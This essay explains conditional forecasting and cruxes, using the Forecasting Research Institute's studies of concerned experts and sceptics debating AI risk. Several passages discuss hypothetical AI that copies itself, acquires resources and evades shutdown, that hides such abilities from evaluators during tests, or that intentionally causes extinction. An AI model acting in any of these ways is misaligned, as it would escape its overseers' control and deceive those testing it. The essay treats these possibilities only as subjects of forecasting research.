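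Two people could agree on every number in the table and still seem to disagree. One says that the law would lower the risk to 10%, and the other says that the risk is 23% given that the law passes. Their dispute is verbal, and they should ban the phrase "given that". VOI and VOD need the evidential reading of that phrase because they measure how beliefs change in response to news. So a high score can't show whether anyone should try to cause or prevent the event.

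In the conditional trees study, experts thought extinction would be more than twice as likely if AI systems shut people out of things like banking and voting by 2030 as it would be if they didn't. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study agreed that such a warning shot would suggest that AI is dangerous, but thought it might also frighten governments into acting, and couldn't see why the experts were so sure which effect was larger. A single conditional probability combines both effects, so two people could give the same probability for opposite reasons. To find out whether they had, they would have to forecast the government's response separately.

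### Conditional pairs and markets

Forecasting sites now let people make such forecasts in public. A conditional pair on Metaculus has a parent question and a child question, and forecasters predict the child twice, once for each answer to the parent. In an example from Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs*, the parent is whether Microsoft's search engine Bing will reach 5% of the market by March 2024, and the child is whether the market value of Alphabet, which owns Google, will be below $1 trillion by 2025. Forecasters gave the child a 56% chance if Bing reached 5%. A conditional pair can show that two people disagree about whether the two outcomes are related, even when they agree on how likely each one is.

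Metaculus notes that the parent might cause the child or that something else might drive both, so pairs have the same ambiguity as the regulation example. They are also slow to test, and only the branch that comes true can be scored. If the parent has a 5% chance, forecasters will probably never find out how good their "if yes" forecast was.

In Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute invited the public to forecast the extinction question, four of the study's most informative indicators, and a pair of questions linking each indicator to extinction. This lets more people take part than a study with eight raters does. But scoring will give them little reason to forecast carefully, because the extinction question stays open until 2100.

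In a conditional market, people bet on such questions with money or points. Suppose a ticket costs 30 cents. It pays $1 if the regulations pass and a major AI accident follows within two years, and nothing if they pass and no accident follows. If the regulations don't pass, buyers get their 30 cents back. Because of the refund, a buyer only needs to consider what happens if the regulations pass, so the price is roughly the traders' probability of an accident in that case. A second market can cover the case where they don't pass.

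Markets have an advantage over surveys because traders who know something have a reason to correct a bad price. But the price still gives the evidential answer. The accident ticket may cost more in the market where the law passes simply because traders expect governments to pass the law when AI looks dangerous. If the condition is unlikely, most bets will end in refunds, so few people will bother to research it. Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, so markets are better suited to links between nearer events, such as an AI escaping and a government then restricting AI companies.

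### Can language models find the cruxes?

Language models could make cruxes easier to find. *The promise of conditional forecasting* describes a small test at Manifest, a forecasting conference, in 2023. Half the participants wrote crux questions for hard problems, such as what share of the world's married couples will be same-sex in 2050. The other half made forecasts on the questions, which were used to calculate each question's VOI. The set also included questions from a version of GPT-3.5 that the organizers had trained for the task. The judges didn't know which questions came from the model, and on average its questions scored as more informative. This was a single session, and the participants wrote their questions on the spot, so the result shows only that a model that is now very old could compete with forecasting enthusiasts who had little time.

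*CruxBench* (2026) tests models on this skill more systematically. A model receives a long-range question and writes several yes-or-no cruxes that should resolve earlier. When a crux resolves, the researchers compare a forecasting platform's forecasts on the long-range question from just before and after. This lets them measure actual changes in belief, while the conditional trees study had to rely on people's predictions of how their own beliefs would change.

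Each crux resolves only one way, so nobody sees how forecasters would have reacted to the other answer. Averaging over many cruxes helps. If a certain kind of crux resolves yes 30% of the time, reactions to a yes will make up 30% of the average, which is the weight the VOI formula gives them. It is harder to separate the effect of a crux from the effect of other news. If a crux about chip exports resolves on the day a major new model comes out, the change in the forecast may have nothing to do with chips.

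Someone who asks a model for advice may also want to know the cruxes of its answer. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) compares ways of finding them, such as asking the model in advance or reading through its written reasoning after it answers. The paper proposes running the model many times on the same question and looking at what differs between the runs. One of its questions is whether Frontier Airlines will file for bankruptcy. Cash is a crux if some runs conclude that the airline has plenty and others that it is running out, and their forecasts differ accordingly, but not if every run has the same belief about cash. Across four families of models, asking for the cruxes in advance worked worse than a random shuffle.

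This is a narrower idea of a crux than the one behind VOI. Every run might assume that Frontier is short of cash, but change its forecast if it learned that a bank had just lent the airline a billion dollars. Cash would then explain none of the variation between runs but could still have a high VOI. Comparing runs can show why a model's answers vary, but finding out what would change them also requires giving the model new facts.

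## What did concerned experts and sceptical forecasters find when they looked for cruxes together?

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute gave 22 people eight weeks to find out why they disagreed about AI risk. The 11 in the "concerned" group thought AI might well cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the 11 sceptics thought this very unlikely. Rosenberg and colleagues, who ran the project, asked them to look for cruxes that would resolve by 2030.

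A catastrophe counted only if humanity died out, or if for at least a million years either fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was smaller than $1 trillion a year, roughly 1% of its present size.

The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. All had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field. The organizers found them by asking staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, and then searching more widely.

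The sceptics began with a reading list on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, where they summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant 31. Participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas, and the organizers turned the most promising into 37 forecasting questions, a few of which overlapped.

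This work changed few minds. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six gave policy as their reason, since governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring. By the end, the lowest estimate in the concerned group was 2.4% and the highest among the sceptics was 2%, so those two participants were closer to each other than to most of their own side.

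One sceptic, whose initial forecast was one in a hundred million, said on a call that there was perhaps a 50% chance that the next seven years would change it, and that any change would almost certainly be upward. The sceptic then noticed that this broke the averaging rule and multiplied the forecast by ten.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: the two sides had not engaged properly with each other's arguments, they expected different things by 2030, they expected different things in the long run, or they had different worldviews that went well beyond AI.

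### Did the two sides understand each other?

In a survey at the end of the new study, participants listed the best arguments for each side, and the two groups' lists largely matched. The concerned group knew the sceptics' arguments that it would be very hard to kill everyone, that many separate things would have to go wrong, and that the case for danger was mostly theoretical. The sceptics knew the concerned group's arguments that alignment was a hard technical problem, that AI was advancing quickly, and that companies had reasons to be careless. This is evidence against the suggestion, made by critics of the 2022 tournament, that many of its participants never properly heard the case for concern.

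When the sceptics summarized the case for concern, they left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that humanity survives only if many things go right. They were also much more likely than the concerned group to mention caution, the idea that people should prepare for a terrible outcome even if it is unlikely. Some sceptics may therefore have thought that the concerned group was asking for prudence about a remote danger, when it was arguing that the danger wasn't remote.

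Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence on this point "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems right, because they chose sceptics who had already been through a tournament designed to let people persuade each other and had remained unpersuaded. Such sceptics are useful for finding the reasons behind a disagreement, but their responses can't show how someone new to the arguments would react.

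### What they expected by 2030

The groups disagreed about many near-term events. The table shows some of their median forecasts for these events, and how likely each group thought catastrophe would be if the event happened and if it didn't. Each number is a separate median and may come from a different person, so the two risks in a row, weighted by the event's probability, don't have to average to the group's overall risk.

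| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event (concerned / sceptics) | Concerned group's risk if yes / if no | Sceptics' risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US government requires testing of AI systems before release | 80% / 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| AI can reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines | 65% / 70% | 25% / 16% | 0.12% / 0.12% |
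| AI solves one of a list of famous open mathematics problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

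The groups disagreed most on the question about required testing, but its answer wouldn't change the median person's view of the risk in either group. Like the literary prize that Maya and Tom considered, the question can only test forecasts.

The questions about required testing and economic growth were two of six that had a VOI of zero for the median person in both groups. Economic growth often comes up in arguments about AI, but participants pointed out that the American economy had grown by more than 4% a year in the late 1990s, so a few more years like that would be little evidence about AI. A question about much faster growth mattered far more to the concerned group. Both groups also thought it important whether capable AI systems tend to seek resources and resist shutdown whatever their goals are. But the organizers' question about whether researchers would publish four peer-reviewed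 examples of this scored zero, partly because some participants thought such examples would be easy to produce. A question can therefore score low because it was badly chosen, even if its subject is important.

The groups also had different cruxes. Questions about alignment research and war between major powers were the most informative for the concerned group. Many sceptics doubted that anything could kill everyone, so they were more interested in whether superforecasters would come to expect a technology that could. They would also worry more if an AI swung an election by itself. At least half the people in each group had one question that was quite informative for them. The median concerned participant's most informative question had 5.3% of the maximum VOI, and the median sceptic's had 9.5%.

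But participants had only about ten minutes for each of 33 questions, and about an hour for each of the other four. When the organizers asked in a ten-minute question whether the US would be carrying out at least four of 12 policy ideas for AI by 2030, the concerned group's median was 65% and the sceptics' was 15%. In an hour-long question, they asked about at least five of the same 12, which should be less likely, since a government that carries out five has also carried out four. The concerned group's median fell to 36%, but the sceptics' rose to 50%. The wording of the two questions differed slightly, but hardly enough to explain the sceptics' increase.

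The concerned group also gave inconsistent answers about a pair of AI disasters, the second deadlier or costlier than the first. After ten minutes, its median estimate of the risk if this happened was 37%. After an hour it was 17%, which meant that the disasters would lower the group's estimate of the risk. Individual estimates after an hour ranged from 6% to 90%. Someone who expects a disaster to make governments take the risk seriously will find it much less worrying than someone who sees it as proof that nobody is in control.

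### The best convergent crux

The question that looked most likely to bring the groups together was whether METR or a similar organization would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild". METR, formerly ARC Evals, tests whether advanced AI systems could be catastrophically dangerous. The question, in either its ten-minute or its hour-long version, was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The next most successful question was best for only seven pairs.

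When the pairs were ranked by how much of their disagreement the question should remove, the median pair was a sceptic and a concerned participant, with the aliases Blake and Yael respectively.

| | Blake's risk | Yael's risk | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find the three abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

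Blake gives a 15% chance that evaluators will find these abilities, and Yael gives 31.5%. The geometric mean of their odds gives a compromise of 22.17%. The expected gap is then 0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, which is one point less than now. Rosenberg and colleagues report 21.48 points, a reduction of 1.2. They seem to have applied VOD's 5.35% reduction in disagreement, which is based on logarithms, to a gap in percentage points. Either way, the best question they found leaves about 95% of this pair's disagreement in place.

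Even that one point depends on Blake's forecast. By Yael's probabilities, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because Yael's possible future estimates must average to the present one and Blake's barely change. By Blake's probabilities, it is 20.9 points, because Blake is more confident that evaluators won't find these abilities and so expects Yael to become less worried.

Some pairs would narrow their disagreement more. Riley, who is concerned, puts the risk at 30% and gives the evaluators a 55% chance of finding the abilities. If they didn't find them, Riley would lower the risk estimate to about 24%. Flint, a sceptic, puts the risk at 1.1% and the chance of finding the abilities at 1%. Answering the question should remove 23% of their disagreement, mainly because Riley has a firm expectation that could turn out to be wrong.

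Most participants thought a yes would be bad news. Kim, a sceptic, would raise their forecast from 0.02% to 5%, because a self-copying AI that nobody could find might secretly work towards its own goal. But Ume, a concerned participant, would lower theirs from 60% to 3%. Ume thought that a misaligned model clever enough to do all this would also be clever enough to hide it in a test, so a model that showed it would probably be aligned. If evaluators never found the abilities, Ume would become slightly more worried.

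The study asked about only one crux at a time. A sceptic might change their mind much more than the separate answers suggest if evaluators found these abilities, AI wrote and released better AI without permission, and a disaster followed. In the later conditional trees study, superforecasters expected a combination of events to change their views a lot. So we can't use the 5% figure to estimate how much of the disagreement might be gone by 2030 if several surprising things happen.

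### Cruxes that would push them apart

The worst question for narrowing the disagreement was whether at least three of five well-known alignment researchers will say by 2030 that their estimates of the risk have halved. Riley, who is also in the median pair for this question, would drop from 30% to 15% if they did and rise to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, the sceptic in the pair, put the risk at practically zero and would stay there either way. Claire gives a 1% chance that the researchers will become that much less worried, and Riley gives 20%. Using a compromise between those two probabilities, the expected gap between the pair's risk estimates grows from 30 points to about 33.

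This was the concerned group's most informative question resolving by 2030. It scored 2.4% of the maximum VOI for the median concerned participant but zero for the median sceptic. The sceptics' most informative question was whether the tournament's median superforecaster will put the risk at 5% or more in 2030. It scored 1.15% for the median sceptic and 0.43% for the median concerned participant. Each group would be most likely to move towards the views of its own peers.

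If people whose judgement I trust change their minds, they have probably seen something that would convince me too, so these questions are less tribal than they sound. Gus, a sceptic, didn't dismiss the alignment researchers entirely, and said of a change in their views, "It would in reality depend on why they are changing their mind". But these questions are weak cruxes because they don't identify what would change the peers' minds. Someone who wants to know what would persuade a superforecaster has to ask the same question about the other superforecasters.

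The ranking is also uncertain. The organizers drew repeated random samples from the 11 people in each group to see how much the results depended on who took part. The question about superforecasters ranked above each of the sceptics' other questions in about three quarters of these samples, but much of the order below the top few was noise. The organizers also discarded more answers to the superforecaster question as impossible or implausible than to any other, four of the 13 sets discarded in the whole study.

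Another divergent crux was whether the world economy will grow by at least 15% in a single year by 2070. The concerned group gave this a median chance of 43% and the sceptics gave 2%, and every sceptic gave a lower chance than every concerned participant. For the concerned group, this question was more informative than any question resolving by 2030. But ten participants thought such growth would mean a higher risk, eight thought it would mean a lower one, and four thought it would make no difference.

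The concerned group was itself divided. Vincent would put the risk at 60% if the growth happened and 14% if it didn't, because an AI powerful enough to transform the economy would probably be powerful enough to destroy humanity. Stella would put it at 1% with the growth and 20% without it. She had noticed that the question's rules exclude anything produced by AI that humans don't control, so on her reading a yes means that people have built enormously powerful AI and still control it.

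Part of this disagreement may be verbal. If Vincent was picturing growth from any AI and Stella was picturing only growth from AI under human control, they were answering different questions. The organizers could have asked about the two kinds of growth separately.

### How much of the dispute was about dates and definitions?

A participant suggested asking about a wider range of outcomes over a longer period. The groups then looked much closer together, at least by one measure.

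| Outcome | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 20 |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 | 31 |
| Any severe harm from AI before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27 |
| Any severe harm from AI in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 |

The severe harms were extinction, a fall in the population to less than half its 2023 level, and a collapse in well-being. A collapse meant that people in the median country would rate their lives below 4 out of 10 because of AI. In the years just before the study, the median country was Bolivia, at 5.7.

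Counting more kinds of harm reduces the ratio between the groups' forecasts from 167 to 4.6, but it widens the gap in percentage points. Only extending the period brings the forecasts closer by both measures. The concerned group put a 35% chance on severe harm before 2100, 3% on the following century and 1% on the eight centuries after that. The sceptics put 7.6%, 12% and 20% on the same periods. The sceptics' three medians add up to almost 40%, but their median for no severe harm was 70%, which implies a 30% chance of such harm. Medians often don't add up, so the difference between 40% and 30% may not mean much.

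The two groups also feared different things, at least before 2100. The sceptics' median forecasts were 4% for a collapse in well-being caused by people misusing AI and 2.5% for one caused by AI without human intent, both higher than the concerned group's. The sceptics' medians for the three ways AI could cause extinction added up to less than 0.1%, compared with 15.5% for the concerned group. So when both groups say there is a substantial chance of severe harm from AI, their agreement is partly verbal in Chalmers' sense, because many of the sceptics have a surveillance state in mind while the concerned group is mostly thinking of extinction.

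The term "powerful AI" raised a similar problem. The study defined it as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and both groups gave about a 90% chance that it will exist by 2100. But the concerned group's median estimate for the year AI will have replaced humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

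Some sceptics expected that, during those centuries, the remaining 5% of tasks would be important and hard to automate, as with self-driving cars, where the last difficult situations took far longer than the first easy ones. Others thought robots would lag behind, that AI would run short of useful training data, or that it would stay a tool like the internet. The sceptics also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4%. Two people can therefore agree on 90% and still imagine very different machines, one that outperforms people at everything and one that still relies on them for the hardest tasks.

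It helps to ask anyone who gives a figure for "AI risk" which harm they mean and by when. Some sceptics were quite worried by their own numbers. Gus said the sceptics would consider even 1% a high risk, and another said governments should react the same way to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance. These two might have agreed with many concerned participants about policy.

Some of the disagreement remains even when definitions and dates match. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that powerful AI will intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, and the sceptics gave about 0.02%. Both groups were forecasting the same event by the same date, so this dispute is predictive. It depends largely on how fast AI will go from matching people to far surpassing them, and on whether such an AI would have goals that give it a reason to kill everyone. Sceptics thought such goals were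 possible but only a small part of a huge range. Concerned participants replied that almost any ambitious goal might give an AI a reason to seek the resources people depend on, or to stop people from interfering.

### Different worldviews

The fourth explanation is that the groups reason differently about the future in general. Sceptics tended to start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly and that detailed theories about the future usually turn out wrong. Concerned participants tended to start from what happened to other species after humans arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while concerned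 participants thought it was the claim that people would survive alongside something much more intelligent.

Teshi, a concerned participant, said that sceptics list the things that have to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned people do the same with the things that have to go right for it to survive. Suppose each list has five independent items, each with a 50% chance. Multiplying them gives about 3%, which is the chance of extinction on the first list and the chance of survival on the second. The two people would then put the chance of extinction at about 3% and 97%, even though both did the arithmetic correctly. They should argue about which list is right, and particularly about whether an item such as "developers solve alignment" is needed for survival or is only one of several ways to survive.

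Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary of the study, one reader objected that this isn't a difference in worldview unless the same people also trust such arguments on other subjects. If they trust them only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another reader suggested that the concerned group had to rely on such arguments, because explaining why they expect a break with the past takes several steps, while people who expect the future to resemble the past can point to the past. The first reader accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them.

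One could test for a general difference in worldview by asking both groups questions about other subjects, such as pandemics or energy, where theory and historical experience suggest different answers. The study didn't do this, so the evidence for such a difference comes mostly from what people wrote while arguing about AI. The organizers also wondered whether personality played a part, since the sceptics spent more time on each question and were better at meeting deadlines.

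### What has happened since 2023

Most of the questions have a 2030 deadline, and several can't resolve before then because they depend on a poll, survey or stock index on a particular date. But the mathematics question has almost certainly resolved early. The question was whether AI would be responsible for solving one of the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's 1900 list, one of the remaining Millennium Prize problems (each worth $1 million), or the Collatz conjecture.

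On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow (reported on the blog Computational Complexity, 2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that is on both Hilbert's list and the Millennium list. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof takes up 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs.

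Under the study's rules, AI is responsible for a solution if a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy judges that people found the key pieces by prompting it. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search himself and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A strict panel might hesitate to hold AI responsible for that proof. But the study requires only one solved problem, and OpenAI had already solved Navier–Stokes.

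In 2023 the sceptics gave this a 20% chance and the concerned group gave it 10%. An onlooker comparing only their forecasts should therefore double her odds in favor of the sceptics. The study's sceptics doubted that AI would destroy humanity, which is different from expecting little from AI. They were also slightly more optimistic than the concerned group about AI writing long programs without bugs.

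If people react as they said they would, the proofs should change either group's estimate of the risk very little. The concerned group's median estimate was slightly lower if the answer was yes than if it was no, so if anything the group expected to find the proofs slightly reassuring.

Some people who worry about AI see it differently. Williams quotes Yudkowsky, who calls the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and says people had named it in advance. Yudkowsky may be thinking of examples like the one in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which an AI that has to prove the hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware. But the danger in Bostrom's story comes from what the AI does to get the proof, and Claude helped to find one without doing anything like that. Williams also considers the opposite possibility, that the skills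 needed for such a proof don't extend far beyond mathematics and programming.

The participants have one good reason to react more strongly than they predicted. They were asked about 2030, and the answer came in 2026. Two Millennium problems were solved within three months, and OpenAI released hundreds of other results in between. Even after Navier–Stokes, according to Williams, superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Someone who said in 2023 that a yes by 2030 would make no difference could reasonably be more impressed by this. But they should say so and revise their estimate of how fast AI is advancing, rather than claim to have expected it. People also don't always react as they predict. During the study, concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet three of them lowered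 those estimates because of the attention AI was getting from policymakers.

The question about AI copying itself is harder to judge than the one about mathematics. Evaluators have to find all three abilities, either in the real world or in realistic tests, and each evaluator applies its own standard of what counts as effective. If they disagree, a panel decides. A model that can copy itself to another computer but leaves an obvious trail would meet only part of the requirement. Zoe and Stella, two concerned participants, thought avoiding shutdown would be much harder than the other two abilities. Some sceptics worried instead that evaluators might judge the conditions met too easily. Eve thought safety organizations would have strong incentives to say a model had technically met them, and Blake distinguished between a model that does these things under pressure from a tester and one that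 does them unprompted.

Most of the expected narrowing between the groups comes from the question resolving no, by which point the concerned group would have seen seven more years of progress without these abilities appearing. That can't happen before 31 December 2030, although the question could resolve yes at any time.

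## Which side's short-term AI forecasts were more accurate, and does that bear on the long term?

Most questions from the 2023 study won't resolve until 2030, but forecasts from an earlier project have started to resolve. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. About half were superforecasters, and the others were specialists in these threats or in existential risk generally. The median forecast of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

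The tournament's organizers could not pay forecasters for being right about 2100. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, a proposal for this kind of tournament, argues that debates about existential risks stall because people have no reliable way to weigh competing claims. The organizers therefore asked about near, middle and distant dates together. They plan to check whether forecasters who were accurate about 2024 are also accurate about 2030 and 2050.

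The participants worked through four stages, partly in teams that wrote explanations of their forecasts. The incentives rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Some bonuses went to people who were both persuasive and good at predicting what other participants would forecast. The organizers want to know whether skill at predicting other people's forecasts is an early sign of reliable long-range forecasting.

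*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant doubted that written comment threads suited such complex topics, and another recalled waiting more than a week for replies. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

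The participants most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators. Karger and colleagues also found that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They suspect that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when they won't soon be proved wrong. But the same pattern would appear if the worried participants expected danger only from AI far more capable than today's. The worried participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was. That fits Karger and colleagues' explanation slightly better, though people with good reasons for a belief often assume that others share it.

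### Scoring the first 38 questions

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend.

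Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. The table shows the probabilities they gave to four outcomes that occurred. MATH consists of competition math problems, MMLU of exam questions from many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
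| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests including MATH.

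Better language models tend to raise all four scores together, so the four ratios can't be multiplied as if the results were independent. Doing so would give about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts' view of AI progress. A superforecaster who learned how well AI had done on MATH would probably raise her 7.2% probability for the MMLU result. If she raised it to 50%, and an expert raised his from 25% to 60%, the MMLU ratio would be 1.2 instead of 3.5.

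Suppose, at the extreme, that AI could win Olympiad gold only if it also reached the other three scores. The chance of all four results would then equal the chance of gold alone, which is 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters, so the combined ratio would be 3.7. The right ratio is probably between 3.7 and 65, and much closer to 3.7.

The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, about twice the superforecasters' median, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The AI experts may have forecast AI better than the superforecasters because they understood it better, or because specialists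 usually expect rapid progress in their own field and AI happened to progress rapidly.

### Were the accurate forecasters more worried?

The Forecasting Research Institute divided the participants into four groups by the accuracy of their short-term forecasts and compared the groups' estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concluded that short-term accuracy is so far only limited evidence about whose long-term estimates are more credible.

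The result doesn't show that insight into AI is useless for judging its dangers. The accuracy scores also covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons and renewable energy. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly, so a person could score well by always predicting little change. Comparing people's views on AI risk with their accuracy on AI questions alone would be more relevant, but so few of those questions were resolved that the result would be mostly noise.

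Two other pieces of evidence conflict. Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every kind of catastrophe, but a person with typical opinions can easily predict what others think, even when typical opinion is wrong. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that some forecasters with excellent records elsewhere, including the group Samotsvety and the Metaculus community, give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter, who shares those higher estimates, warned that the sample was tiny.

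The long-term estimates may be unreliable. When the organizers asked members of the public about extinction using odds instead of percentages, the answers were about a million times lower. Superforecasters and experts are probably less sensitive to wording, but nobody had tested that. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, says researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events.

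### Have the groups changed since?

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry every month. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer too.

The experts on this panel have also underestimated AI progress on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, but it did so with five correct answers out of 15, so the jump is less impressive than it looks in percentages.

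Experts and superforecasters usually gave similar answers in that survey, and where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress. People disagreed more within each group than the two groups did with each other. A quarter of the superforecasters thought AI would solve at least 60% of the programming problems by 2030. Panelists also reached similar forecasts for different reasons. Some explained the high value of AI companies as a bubble, while others thought AI agents would let those companies earn far more without hiring.

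By the spring of 2026 the superforecasters were no longer the more cautious group, as these median answers show.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will AI beat superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting? | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |
| When will AI succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours? | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
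| If most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, when will that happen? | 2050 | 2047 | not reported |

The answers about eight-hour tasks and AGI come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The same survey repeated a question from mid-2025 about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards are 7, electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9. In nine months the public's average barely changed, but the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, so the gap between those two groups halved.

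The AGI question is about what the panel will agree on. A person who expects AGI in 2040 could answer 2050 because she thinks her colleagues will be slow to admit it has arrived. Readers found an error in how *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's launch post for the panel, had presented another question of this kind, and the institute corrected it.

The ForecastBench question has partly been answered. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI drew level with superforecasters in 2026, earlier than any of the three groups' median forecasts for when AI would take the lead. But Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that many of those who gave early dates thought the milestone would mean little, partly because many of the questions reward looking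 up data. Good Judgment has an interest in that view because it sells superforecasters' predictions. Its point is still fair, since two people can both forecast 2028 and disagree about whether the milestone matters.

Superforecasters, who expected fast progress, were also the most optimistic about AI's effects. About 70% of them expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public, who expected the slowest progress. These figures don't show what any group thinks about extinction, since someone can expect AI to be good on balance and still see a serious risk of disaster.

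### The forecasts of people who expected fast progress

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its followers to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analyzed the 421 responses. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, like human extinction.

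| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended AI research problems (human baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixes to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
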